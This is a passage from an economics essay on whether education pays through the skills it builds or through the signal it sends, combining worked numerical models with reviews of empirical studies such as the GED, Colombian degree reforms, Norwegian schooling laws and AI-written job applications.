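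When employers can see only schooling, 2 units are not enough. A less able worker who took them would earn 6, spend 4 and keep 2, more than her 1.25. To deter her, the able must go on until copying them is no longer worthwhile:

2(1 + y) − y² = 1.25, which gives y = 2.32.

The able then have a payoff of 3.95. They take 16 per cent more schooling than they should, but this lowers their payoff by only about 1 per cent. The extra schooling costs each of them 0.70 and raises her output by 0.65, a net loss of 0.05. Counting all the extra schooling as waste would overstate the loss by a factor of more than thirteen.

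The loss is small because able people need only a little more schooling than is best for them, and near that level the benefit of extra schooling almost covers its cost. If the two groups' costs of schooling are more alike, able people need more of it.

| Cost to the less able | Schooling the able need | What the able keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2y² | 2 | 4 |
| y² | 2.32 | 3.95 |
| 0.8y² | 2.81 | 3.68 |
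| 0.6y² | 3.60 | 2.71 |

If y units of schooling cost the less able 1.2y², copying the able is not worth it even at 2 units, so the able can signal at no extra cost. If the cost is 0.6y², the able lose about a third of what they could have had. Knowing that schooling also acts as a signal is therefore not enough to work out how much is wasted.

With many types of worker, signalling can also lead abler people to get more schooling, a benefit that the two-group example leaves out. In Spence's 1981 model, abler people should get more schooling because it adds more to their output, but employers who cannot see ability can reward it only through schooling. Spence showed that when schooling is productive, people are better off on average with a weak link between ability and low schooling costs than with no link, because abler people then tend to get more education. He wrote that "at least some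 signaling is beneficial", though the market tends to produce too much of it.

The distribution of spending on education is as much of a problem as the total. Suppose 1 per cent more schooling raises output by half a per cent, and people whose schooling costs are 1 per cent lower are on average 1 per cent abler. In Spence's model, a typical person then gets 2.25 times the efficient amount of schooling, and her income after schooling costs is a quarter less than it could have been. But someone whose ability is more than one and a half times what is usual for people with her schooling costs gets too little schooling, because employers judge her by it and so underpay her. Spence worried about talented people whose schooling is expensive for reasons such as family income. An across-the-board cut in education would hurt them further.

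### What could offset the extra schooling

Income tax discourages schooling if people pay tax on their higher earnings but cannot deduct all the money and effort they put into study. In the example where able people need 2.32 units of schooling to signal their ability, a flat tax of about 16.5 per cent reduces this to the efficient level of 2. If employers could see ability, the same tax would cut able people's schooling to 1.67 units, which is too little. When employers cannot see ability, the incentive to signal offsets this effect of the tax.

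Miller (1981) took this further in *Incentives and the Optimally Imperfect Information Structure* by considering a government that wants to redistribute income between more and less able workers but can tax only earnings, not ability. If employers can see productivity, an able worker can get very little schooling, earn as little as a less able one and collect the same subsidy. If employers pay by schooling, she has to get as much schooling as the less able do to pass as one of them, which makes doing so less attractive. Miller found that the government can do at least as well when no employer observes productivity directly and everyone has to signal. With the tax set optimally, the able get the right amount of schooling and the less able get too little, so nobody over-invests. The model is restrictive, because workers don't choose their hours and job assignment doesn't affect output.

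Benefits to other people work in the same direction. If colleagues learn from an educated worker, or she is more useful to her neighbours, she takes too little schooling when she considers only her own pay. In the example, each unit adds 2 to an able worker's own output. If it also brought others a benefit of 0.32, or 16 per cent of that, the right amount for her would be 2.32 units. Neither offset justifies unlimited signalling, though. A benefit of 0.32 would not justify 3.60 units, and neither offset justifies preparation that teaches nothing useful.

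### Competition between schools

In *Signaling Design*, Camboni, Niu and colleagues (2025) let schools as well as students choose the signal. Each school sets a fee and decides how much its grades reveal about students' effort. This effort is a burden on students and produces nothing. Employers hire only people who have attended a school.

Suppose Spence's two groups are equal in size, with members who produce 1 and 2 respectively. A school with no rivals gives everyone the same certificate whatever they do, and employers pay anyone who has it the average output, 1.5. Students make no effort, so nothing is wasted, but the school charges 1.5, which is their entire wage. Some business schools withhold grades from employers, which Camboni and colleagues mention as an example of an uninformative signal.

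Competition between identical schools drives fees down to zero. If the certificates still revealed nothing, every student would keep 1.5. But a rival school could set an exam that takes 0.6 units of effort. If employers took its graduates to be able, an able student would keep 1.7 there and a less able one only 1.4, so the able would switch. The first school's certificate would then be worth only 1, so the less able would switch too, to get 1.4. To keep employers believing that its graduates are able, the rival has to raise the requirement to 1 unit. This is the Riley outcome, and average income after effort falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

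Competition therefore gives students the whole surplus but makes it smaller. Camboni and colleagues also found other possible outcomes, but used an extended version of the D1 rule to single out this one as the most robust. That rule is doubtful when nearly everyone is able, and so is the prediction. Competition can also increase the surplus if some workers would do an employer more harm than good. A school with no rivals would normally set a fee and an effort requirement that only productive students were willing to meet. But if students cannot borrow enough to pay a high fee, or the government caps it, the school may make more money by admitting everyone. Competing schools would still separate productive students from unproductive ones, and the better hiring that results could be worth the extra effort.

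Public provision would not necessarily prevent excessive spending. Stiglitz modelled a single school system, paid for by a tax on wages, in which a majority of voters decides how intensive education should be. More intensive education teaches more and also grades people more accurately. If abilities are skewed like incomes, with a long upper tail, most voters are above the most common level of ability. Inaccurate grades mix these voters, on average, with more people below them than above them, so they gain from better grading and vote for more education than maximises output. If most voters have no idea how able they are, they vote for too little education instead.

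Limiting what schools reveal may also move the spending elsewhere. In one of Stiglitz's examples, each worker has two traits, each scored 1 or 2, and the worker's output is the two scores multiplied together. Schools can test one trait and employers the other. Half the workers score 2 on the trait schools test, and two thirds score 2 on the trait employers test. If the school's test costs 1.6 and the employer's costs 1.4, each kind of worker keeps at least 1.67 after testing costs when schools do the testing, and at most 1.6 when employers do. The employer's test is cheaper, but more workers take it, and abolishing the school test would leave everyone worse off.

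## When a signal informs and when it stops informing

How much people put into a signal does not determine how much others learn from it. In Camboni and colleagues' model of a market with competing schools, able students put in effort that produces nothing, but employers learn exactly who is able. When every applicant for a clerk's job holds the same certificate, the employer can't use it to tell them apart, even though they all paid for it.

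A signal can also be informative when it takes little effort to send. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply for short contracts with a price and a brief proposal. Before language models came into use, workers spent an average of 1.47 minutes reading the job post and writing the proposal. Yet a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Among the workers hired, those with better proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even this small effort could deter workers from applying because the average job drew 29 applications, so each one had little chance of success.

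In Spence's example, a unit of education costs the less able workers (Group I) 1, so able workers need 1 unit to separate themselves. Whether that unit costs the able 0.9 or 0.1, the employer learns the same thing. Education informs him as long as there is a level that the able want to reach and the others don't. The waste depends on how much it costs the able to reach that level.

### When money lowers the cost too

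A signal becomes less informative about ability if something else lowers its cost as much as ability does. Family money can do this by paying for tutors or freeing a pupil from part-time work.

Suppose a school has places for half its applicants, who fall into four groups of equal size: able and rich, able and poor, less able and rich, and less able and poor. A place is worth 1 to every applicant. Each exam point costs a less able, poor applicant 1, and ability halves that cost.

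If wealth also halves the cost of a point, that cost is 1/2 for the able and poor, 1/2 for the less able and rich, and 1/4 for the able and rich. The highest scores worth reaching are then 1 for the less able and poor, 2 for the two middle groups and 4 for the able and rich. At a cut-off between 1 and 2, three quarters of the applicants would compete, but there is room for only half of all applicants. Above 2, only the able and rich would try, and half the places would stay empty. So the cut-off settles at 2, where the two middle groups just break even. Both groups face the same costs, so half of each gets in. The able and rich fill half the places and the middle groups a quarter each, so 75 per cent of the students are able and 75 per cent are rich.

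Now suppose wealth cuts the cost of a point to a third. Less able rich applicants then face a cost of 1/3 per point and would go up to 3 points, while able rich applicants face a cost of 1/6 and would go up to 6. Able poor applicants still give up at 2. The two rich groups fill the school at a cut-off of 2, and half of them are able, the same proportion as among all applicants. An employer who hears that someone went to this school can infer that her family is rich, but learns nothing about her ability.

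| Wealth cuts the cost of a point to | Cut-off | Admitted who are able | Admitted who are rich | Spending per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Two thirds | 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.31 |
| A half | 2 | 75% | 75% | 0.375 |
| A third | 2 | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |

Applicants spend the same amount in the first and last rows, although admission reveals ability perfectly in one and not at all in the other. The change is abrupt because the example has only four kinds of applicant. It would be gradual with many degrees of ability and wealth.

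The single-crossing condition still holds within each income group but not across the two, since a less able rich applicant finds each point less of a burden than an able poor one does. A school that could see family wealth could therefore solve the problem by giving half the places to each group. The cut-off would be 1 for the poor and 3 for the rich, and only able applicants would be admitted.

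### Higher stakes and gaming

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) built a general model in which people differ in two ways but an observer sees only one number for each person. The first difference is in their natural action, which is the number a person would produce if nobody were judging her, such as the score she would get without cramming. The second is in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise that number. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from the number about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

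Suppose one pupil would score 60 without preparation and another 50. For each unit of stakes, preparation adds 5 points to the first pupil's score and 20 to the second's. With one unit of stakes they score 65 and 70, so the order reverses. If preparation had added 10 points to both scores, the gap would have stayed the same and the examiner would have lost no information.

Universities can allow for this by giving scores less weight, which in turn gives pupils less reason to game them. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out where this process ends in a simple case. A pupil's score is

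natural score + m × w × gaming ability,

where w is the weight the university gives to each point, and m measures the stakes or how easy the test is to game. If the two traits vary equally and independently, the weight that fits the data satisfies

w = 1/(1 + m²w²).

Here w is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from natural performance. It is 1 when m is 0, 1/2 when m is 2 and 1/5 when m is 10.

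In Spence's model, nobody would get an education if nothing depended on it, so employers learn nothing from education unless something is at stake. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people's actions are already informative when nothing is at stake, and stakes can only make them less so. Letting more people see a score can therefore make it less informative for those who already use it. If employers start asking for a university's entrance results, pupils have more reason to cram, and the university learns less from the results.

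Frankel and Kartik advise giving scores less weight than the data justify. When m is 2, cutting the weight from 0.5 to about 0.42 reduces the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46, because pupils game the test less. This is hard to stick to once the scores arrive, because the university would then judge applicants better by using the full weight.

The model leaves open whether gaming ability is itself worth knowing about. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) investigated this using the ENEM, a national exam in Brazil that was first used to compare schools. Selective federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017. Most Brazilians study near home, so the same exam mattered a great deal to pupils in some states and little to similar pupils elsewhere. Reyes and colleagues compared how results changed as universities switched.

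Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school pupils by about 10 per cent, as critics of such exams would expect. But scores also became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. This held even among students on the same courses. Private school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills, especially those that predicted success at university. The earnings data came too early in people's careers to be conclusive.

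This is good evidence that preparation doesn't always make a test less informative. Some of what Frankel and Kartik call gaming ability may be diligence, which universities want. That doesn't make the contest fairer, though, and the result might differ for a test that rewarded narrower tricks.

### Why a college might not want to see scores

People often argue that test scores should be optional because applicants are unequally prepared. In 2019 a third of the more than 900 American colleges using the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores. In 2021–22, during the pandemic, 95 per cent did not. Colleges often say this helps them admit a more diverse class. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) found the argument puzzling, because a college that sees the scores can give them as little weight as it likes and allow for applicants' backgrounds.

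Their proof shows that a college with any test-optional policy could require scores and still admit the same people. It would ask applicants to tick a box if they would have preferred to withhold their scores, and ignore the scores of those who ticked it. Applicants would have the same chances as before, so they would prepare and apply in the same way. Requiring scores is therefore never worse for the college, which may do better by using the extra information. This is true even if some applicants can prepare much more easily than others.

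The proof assumes that the college can choose any admissions rule and keep to it. It also assumes that sitting the test costs nothing and that nobody avoids a college just because it asks for a score. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023), by the same economists, suggests another reason the proof's conclusion might not hold in practice, namely that colleges face public pressure over whom they admit.

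In one of their examples, fencers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the college wants all of them, and the public would accept only those above 40. If every fencer submits a score, the public objects to each one admitted with less than 40. If none does, the public can judge them only by their average, 50, and doesn't object. The college can also use missing scores to reject people. Suppose it wants applicants from New Jersey only if they score above 55, while the public would accept anyone above 25. If the college rejects everyone who submits no score, and treats a missing score as 45, applicants below 45 have no reason to submit. Their average is 22.5, so the public accepts their rejection, although it would have accepted those above 25 if it had seen their scores. Fencers gain from the policy and New Jersey applicants lose.

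The theory explains why a college might choose to know less about its applicants, but there are simpler explanations. One is that when applicants with low scores withhold them, the average submitted score rises, which can improve the college's ranking. Dessein and colleagues cite a review of pre-pandemic policies that let applicants withhold scores. It found that the policies did little for diversity but may have helped colleges in this way.

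### When employers can judge for themselves

Employers often have their own information about workers, from interviews, references or trial periods. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) adds this to Spence's model. In the paper's main case, firms always recognise able workers but sometimes mistake less able workers for able ones, and some firms make this mistake less often than others. Each firm can hire only one worker, so the most accurate firms cannot hire everybody.

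In Spence's numbers, an able worker who gets 1 unit of education keeps 1.5, so she would accept a job at 1.5 that required no education. A firm can afford to pay this if at least half the uneducated applicants who pass its interview are able, because such hires produce at least 1.5 on average. If 80 per cent are able, the firm makes 0.3 per hire. Firms that judge less well pay 2 for educated workers and 1 for uneducated ones, so some able people stop signalling and go to the firms that can recognise them. A degree still proves ability, because only able people get one, but some people without degrees are now able too.

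As more high-ability people skip the degree, the pool of applicants without one improves, and firms find it more worthwhile to interview them. This can produce several equilibria. In one, every high-ability worker still gets a degree, so firms have no reason to look for high-ability people without one. Everyone prefers the equilibria with less signalling.

Kurlat and Scheuer found that there is always an equilibrium in which signalling falls to zero as less able workers become rare, unlike in the Riley outcome. They also found that when firms sometimes fail to recognise able workers, the able workers who get degrees are the ones whose ability is hardest to see.

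### Credential inflation

Credential inflation is a rise in the level of a signal that people need to stand out. It can make a particular qualification worthless without making the system less informative. Suppose education becomes half as expensive for both of Spence's groups. The level needed then doubles from 1 unit to 2, much as it rises when every applicant hires a tutor, and the able spend the same as before. A person with 1 unit no longer passes for able, but an employer who knows the new level can still tell the groups apart perfectly.

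If education instead becomes cheaper only for Group I, Group II must spend more to distinguish itself, and its spending keeps rising until the two groups' costs are nearly equal. When a unit costs Group I 2/3 instead of 1, Group II needs 1.5 units and spends 0.75. When it costs Group I 0.55, Group II needs about 1.82 units and spends 0.91. The employer can still tell the groups apart in both cases. Once Group I's cost falls to 0.5, the same as Group II's, no level of education separates the groups, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

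Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models written applications when AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. Stronger applicants may then have to write much better applications to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves, even though employers still identify ability perfectly. In other cases, both groups submit the same application and employers learn nothing from it. Applicants can also offer evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial, but employers have limited capacity for this.

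### When writing became nearly free

On Freelancer.com, employers did lose information. Galdin and Silbert compared about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using a language model to grade how well proposals fitted the job. The average grade rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and was 11.9 for proposals written with the site's own AI tool. Grades could have risen without employers losing information, but better grades also stopped predicting five-star work. Employers had treated a better proposal as equivalent to a price cut of about $26, and this fell to about $15. To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier market and simulated it without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more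 often. This assumes that proposals told employers nothing, though in practice employers still gave them some weight. The combined simulated gains of workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that cover letters on the site had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in wages or the overall hiring rate. University admissions staff have responded by marking down writing that looks AI-generated. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI. In 2025, a detection program flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants as mainly AI-written. Essays had improved, especially in grammar and clarity, but in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written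 essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants. In a separate test, staff gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, but the program flagged only 68 per cent of those essays. Some applicants who wrote their own essays have therefore probably lost marks too.

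## Do employers pay for the skill or the certificate?

People learn very little from writing a cover letter, so when one helps them get hired, it works almost entirely as a signal. A degree is harder to judge because people may learn something in the years it takes. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to work out how much of graduates' extra pay comes from what they learned and how much from what the degree reveals about them.

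Graduates would earn more whether employers pay for the skill or the certificate, so comparing their pay with everyone else's cannot show which it is. Even a perfect experiment might not settle the question. Suppose a government chose school-leavers by lottery to go to university, and the winners later earned more than the losers. They might earn more because they learned more, or because employers mistook them for the abler people who usually go. *When are signaling and human capital theories of education observationally equivalent?* (Marginal Revolution, 2011) discusses this problem.

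A useful test varies either the certificate or the skill while holding the other constant. Autor suggests handing out diplomas at random among people of equal ability and seeing whether the recipients earn more. The economist Bryan Caplan imagines a 22-year-old who never went to college getting a friend to hack into Harvard's computer and give him a diploma and a transcript. Nobody has run either experiment, but exam rules sometimes create similar conditions.

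### The same score with and without a certificate

Americans who leave high school early can take tests for the General Educational Development certificate, or GED, which is meant to be equivalent to a high school diploma. In 1990 there were five tests, and the pass mark varied by state. Someone who averaged at least 45 but scored between 35 and 39 on her worst test would pass in many states but fail in New York or Florida.

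*Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED* (Tyler, Murnane and Willett, 2000) used these differences to compare people with the same scores, only some of whom had the certificate. The data covered about 80,000 dropouts who took the tests at ages 16 to 21, with earnings from Social Security records. The table shows white test-takers' average earnings five years later.

| Test scores | States with the lower pass mark | New York and Florida | Difference |
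|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only under the lower mark | $9,628 (certificate) | $7,849 (no certificate) | $1,779 |
| Pass everywhere | $9,981 (certificate) | $9,676 (certificate) | $305 |

People in the second row all have the certificate, so the $305 reflects other differences between the states. Subtracting it leaves $1,473 after rounding, or about 19 per cent of what the people without a certificate earned. A second comparison, using Texas and three other states with a different low pass mark, gave $1,531. A third gave $907, but its comparison group included people who later retook the tests and passed, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

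These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval around $1,473 runs from about $140 to $2,800. Tyler and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts, which they called a puzzle. In the comparison shown in the table, certificate holders also earned less than the others for the first two years and pulled ahead only later, although a signal should help most when employers know least about a person. The certificate may have got people into jobs that offered training and so raised their pay later. Tyler and colleagues would count that increase as part of the certificate's signalling value.

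Autor points out that a signalling effect would not mean that education is useless, or that GED holders are no more productive than other dropouts. The comparison holds skill constant, so it cannot measure what skill is worth. Employers would have no reason to pay more for the certificate unless its holders were more productive on average.

Later studies did not confirm the effect. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared people who passed in Texas before the pass mark rose in 1997 with people who got the same scores afterwards and failed. They found no sign that the certificate raised earnings. They suggest that Texas had kept its pass mark low for so long that the certificate may have meant little there, but this is harder to accept because Texas was one of the four states behind the earlier estimate of $1,531. In Missouri, Jepsen, Mueser and Troske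 allowed for people retaking the tests and found no significant effect for women. Men earned more in the second year after the test, but the gain did not last. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the certificate had minimal value in the labour market.

In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) studied the ordinary diploma in Texas and Florida, where pupils had to pass an exit exam to get one. The sample was 89,197 pupils who reached the end of twelfth grade without passing and had one last chance, according to Yettick (2014) in *Education Week*. Pupils just above and just below the pass mark had learned about the same amount, and luck largely decided who passed. Clark and Martorell followed them for up to 11 years and found almost no difference in earnings. An earlier working paper of the same title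 (Martorell and Clark, 2010) ruled out an effect of more than 5 or 6 per cent.

This is a demanding test of the signalling account. A pupil who barely passes gets the same diploma as the best in her year, so she would gain a great deal if employers judged her by it alone. But everyone in the sample had spent twelve years at school, and applicants who failed the exam could still tell employers so. If finishing twelfth grade is the real signal of persistence, those who passed and those who failed had both sent it. The study shows that the diploma itself is worth little to weak pupils who have already finished twelfth grade.

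Employers may also rarely check whether applicants have a diploma, so pupils who failed could have claimed to have one. Yettick mentions that in the 1980s the insurer Nationwide requested the school records of 1,200 applicants, with their permission, and got 93 replies.

University results may matter more. Feng and Graetz compared students at the London School of Economics who had narrowly reached a higher class of degree with students who had narrowly missed it. Those with the higher class were more likely to start work in a well-paid industry. This fits the signalling account, although the study covers only the start of their careers.

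### Extra pay for finishing

Pay usually rises more with the final year of a course than with the years before it. Economists call this the sheepskin effect, because diplomas were once made of sheepskin. Suppose each of the first three years of college raises pay by 5 per cent and the fourth raises it by 20 per cent. Students probably do not learn four times as much in their last year, so many researchers treat the extra pay as a reward for the certificate.

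This has two problems. First, a course might be of little use until it is complete. Caplan, who favours the signalling account, illustrates this in *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"* (Bet On It) with a car, which barely runs on three tyres. The second problem is more serious: people who finish differ from people who stop. They may be more able or more persistent, and employers can notice both without looking at a diploma.

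Tyler and colleagues report that, among white Americans who were in tenth grade in 1980, high school graduates earned about 71 per cent more in their mid-twenties than dropouts without a certificate. Allowing for tenth-grade test scores reduces the gap to about 46 per cent. The remaining gap isn't the value of a diploma either, because test scores don't capture persistence. Martorell and Clark's estimates rule out a diploma effect as large as the raw gap between people with and without diplomas, or as large as the adjusted gaps in earlier research. Some of what looks like a sheepskin effect must therefore come from differences between the two groups.

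### A shorter degree with the same name

Arteaga (2018), in *The effect of human capital on earnings*, took the opposite approach by studying a university that taught less for the same degree. In 2006 the Universidad de los Andes, Colombia's top-ranked university, shortened its economics and business degrees from four and a half years to four. Economics lost 12 courses, or 20 per cent of its credits, and business lost six, or 14 per cent.

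An easier degree would normally attract weaker students, and employers might then pay less because the degree had become a worse signal. But Los Andes had a fixed number of places and filled them by rank on a national exam. Arteaga found no drop in entrants' scores and no change in the share who graduated. If the degree had been only a signal, graduates' pay should have stayed the same. Their pay fell by about 16 per cent in economics and 13 per cent in business, relative to the pay of graduates from other leading Colombian universities.

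Arteaga tested other explanations in an earlier version of the paper. Pay also fell among students who had enrolled before the reform but studied under the new rules, so a change in who applied cannot explain the fall. Pay did not fall for law graduates of Los Andes, whose degree had not changed. Comparison groups built to match the trend in pay before the reform gave a wider range of estimates, with falls of 7 to 13 per cent in economics and 5 to 20 per cent in business.

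Employers seem to have noticed the missing courses when they tested applicants. The new curriculum no longer required monetary policy, and the central bank gives applicants a written exam or asks for a presentation. The bank hired 27 per cent of Los Andes candidates from the old curriculum and 6 per cent of those from the new one. Arteaga puts the fall at 17 percentage points after allowing for changes at other universities. The share of Los Andes economists working at the 100 best-paying firms fell from 24 to 14 per cent.

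This is good evidence against pure signalling, but the fall is suspiciously large. A year of schooling usually raises pay by 5 to 10 per cent, and these students lost half a year. Part of the fall may come from competition for a limited number of good jobs. If the central bank turns down a Los Andes graduate, it can hire someone from another university. The Los Andes graduate then earns less, the other graduate earns more, and the gap between the universities widens by both amounts. The country loses only the difference in how well they would have done the job. Some employers also said that students who took fewer electives met fewer professors who could recommend them, which is a loss of contacts rather than skill.

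Arteaga also cites Eble and Hu's study of a Chinese reform that began in 1980 and added a year to primary school without adding coursework. The extra year raised pay by only 2 per cent. Because everyone received it, it did little to distinguish one pupil from another, and Eble and Hu concluded that signalling explains much of the usual return to primary school. But a year spent covering the same material more slowly probably teaches less than an ordinary year, so the result may understate what ordinary schooling is worth.

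### Pupils the rules did not affect

If employers judge people partly by who else has the same schooling, a policy can change the behaviour of pupils it doesn't apply to. Suppose a state raises the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. Pupils who would have left at 15 now leave at 16, which lowers the average ability of those who leave at 16. Abler pupils who had planned to leave at 16 may then stay until 17 so that employers don't confuse them with the pupils who would have left at 15. If schooling only taught skills, these abler pupils would have no reason to change their plans.

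Kevin Lang and David Kropp tested the signalling model in 1986 with American attendance laws, and found that enrolment also rose at ages the laws did not cover. Kelly Bedard used a similar idea in 2001 to study the effect of having a university nearby. Suppose half of high school graduates produce 4 and half produce 2, so employers pay them all 3. Finishing school costs a pupil in the second group 1, and dropouts earn 1.5, so she finishes and keeps 2. If a university opens nearby and the abler half go there, employers will pay only 2 to people who stop after high school. She would then keep only 1 by finishing, so she drops out. In the human capital account, a nearby university gives her no reason to leave school. Bedard found that American areas with universities had both higher university enrolment and higher high school dropout rates.

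Both results are hard to explain if schooling only builds skills. But states that passed stricter laws may also have been building schools and encouraging pupils to stay longer, and a town with a university may offer more jobs to teenagers. The studies also do not show how large the signalling effect is, since a small difference in pay could be enough to change the plans of undecided pupils.

### What employers find out later

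An employer knows more about a worker after three years than after an interview. If he judges her first by her schooling and later by her work, the effect of schooling on her pay should change over time. Economists call this employer learning.

In 2001, Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret tested whether employers first guess workers' ability from their schooling and then gradually correct the guess. They used a survey that followed young Americans into work and included scores from an armed forces aptitude test, which employers generally did not see. Early in people's careers, schooling predicted pay well and the test scores added little. As people gained experience, the scores came to matter more and schooling mattered less among people with the same score, as we would expect if employers were correcting their first guess.

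Fabian Lange estimated the speed of this process in 2007. He found that employers' initial errors shrink by half within three years. A simple learning rule with that speed leaves

3/(3 + t)

of the original error after t years. That is a half after three years, a quarter after nine and a tenth after 27. Suppose a degree makes a new recruit look 10,000 a year more productive than she is. It will add 10,000 to her pay in the first year, 5,000 in the fourth and 2,500 in the tenth. Over a 40-year career, she gets about a fifth of what the degree would have brought if employers never learned. If she discounts later pay at 5 per cent a year, the figure is about 30 per cent, because the early years count for more.

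Employers' fast learning about workers' ability also limits what people will spend on a signal. In Spence's example, passing for an able worker is worth 1 over a working life, so able workers need at least 1 unit of education to keep less able workers from copying them, and it costs them 0.5. If employers' learning reduces that gain to 0.3, able workers need only 0.3 units, which cost them 0.15. Lange concluded that signalling accounts for less than a quarter of the gain from schooling.

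That conclusion depends on a few assumptions. The test measures mainly cognitive ability, and employers might take longer to learn whether someone is reliable. An employer also has little reason to raise a good worker's pay unless other employers can find out what he has learned about her. And a degree may have effects that remain after employers learn what a worker can do. Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013) gives the example of someone whose degree gets her a good first job, where she learns a lot and earns more for the rest of her life. Her employer overestimated her when he hired her, but he never finds out because she becomes as good as he expected.

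*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) combines employer learning with a change in Norwegian law that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different municipalities. If an employer knows that the law made an applicant stay for the extra years, he will not take them as a sign of ability, so he pays only for what she learned in them. If he does not know, he assumes that she chose to stay, and at first also pays for the ability he thinks this shows. He pays less for that presumed ability as he gets to know her work.

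Aryal and colleagues assume that employers knew about the reform when it took place in central municipalities but not when it took place elsewhere. They use the hidden reform to estimate the private return to a year of schooling and the known reform to estimate the social return. They estimated a private return of 7.9 per cent and attributed 70 per cent of it to higher productivity and 30 per cent to signalling. A year of schooling therefore made people about 5.5 per cent more productive, and the other 2.4 percentage points rewarded ability they already had.

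This is probably the best estimate of its kind, because it measures both returns in one country with one reform. Its weak point is the division between municipalities. If schools in the centres were better or worse at using the extra years, or if employers there knew less about the law than Aryal and colleagues assume, signalling alone would not explain the difference between the two estimates.

### Caplan's 80 per cent

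In *The Case Against Education* (2018), Caplan attributes about 80 per cent of the return to education to signalling. He thinks a degree mainly certifies intelligence, conscientiousness and willingness to conform, and he wants governments to spend much less on education. In *Labor Economists vs. Signaling*, a draft excerpt from the book posted on the Bet On It blog, he acknowledges that very few labour economists would accept a share anywhere near that.

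Caplan's case rests on several kinds of evidence. Adults forget most of what they studied, apart from reading, writing and arithmetic, and people seldom apply what they learn in one subject to another. Pay jumps when people finish a degree. Students look for courses with easy marks, which would make little sense if employers paid for what the courses taught. An extra year of schooling also seems to raise a country's income much less than it raises one person's pay, which is what we would expect if much of the personal gain came at other people's expense.

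The argument about easy courses is weaker than it looks, because students may avoid hard courses when they dislike the work or don't know what employers will test. When Los Andes made monetary policy and public finance optional, fewer students took them, and economics graduates' pay then fell. The comparison between countries is also doubtful, because figures on average schooling contain large errors that make the effect of schooling on national income look smaller than it is.

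The economics writer Noah Smith objected that college has many hard-to-measure benefits, such as practice at difficult new mental tasks. Caplan replied, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *a follow up on college and signaling* (2015), that this conceded one of his main points, that most of the payoff has nothing to do with the material professors teach. Smith answered that college also teaches plainly useful skills, including writing, mathematics and programming.

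Smith has the stronger argument here. If working in groups for three years makes someone a better colleague, society gains even if no course covered it. To show that the return to college is signalling, Caplan needs evidence that graduates would have been equally productive without it. He can't establish that by showing that they have forgotten their history lectures. But the hidden benefits Smith describes are hard to test, so they can't count for much without further evidence.

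*Unbundling Returns to Postsecondary Degrees and Skills* (2024) gives Caplan a little support. It followed Colombian college graduates whose skills had been tested in areas such as literacy, numeracy and their own field. People who scored one standard deviation higher in a skill earned only 1 to 3 per cent more on average, while graduates of more reputable institutions earned more than those of vocational public programmes. But the tests may have missed skills that the more reputable institutions teach, and the paper treats degrees and test scores as measures of different kinds of human capital.

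Employer learning is a bigger problem for Caplan. For signalling to make up 80 per cent of the return, employers would have to keep misjudging people for decades, or first jobs would need to have very lasting effects. He could reply that Lange measured how fast employers discover intelligence, and that employers learn about conscientiousness and conformity more slowly. That reply works less well against the Norwegian estimate, which does not require a separate measure of each trait. However, the estimate concerns compulsory schooling, and Caplan's claim is strongest for college.

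### Whether the return can be divided at all

The signalling and human capital shares of the return to education need not add up to 100 per cent, though both sides of this dispute assume they do. For example, a skill and the certificate for it might affect annual pay as follows.

| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| With the skill | 42,000 | 50,000 |

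Having both the skill and the certificate adds 10,000. A worker with only the skill cannot get a job that uses it, and one with only the certificate gets the job but soon loses it.

Suppose the skill and the certificate together raise pay by 10,000. A researcher might compare skilled people with and without the certificate, as Tyler and colleagues tried to do, find that the certificate adds 8,000, and conclude that signalling accounts for 80 per cent of the return. Another might compare certificate holders with and without the skill, as Arteaga did, find that the skill adds 9,000, and conclude that human capital accounts for 90 per cent. The two shares add up to 170 per cent, even though both measurements are correct.

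In *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (2018; revised journal version 2021), Huntington-Klein argued that data of this kind cannot settle how much of the return to education comes from skill and how much from signalling. The objection also applies to the Norwegian 30 per cent if it is treated as a figure for education in general. Aryal and colleagues studied the years that a law added to compulsory schooling, and a similar study of master's degrees could find a very different figure without contradicting theirs.

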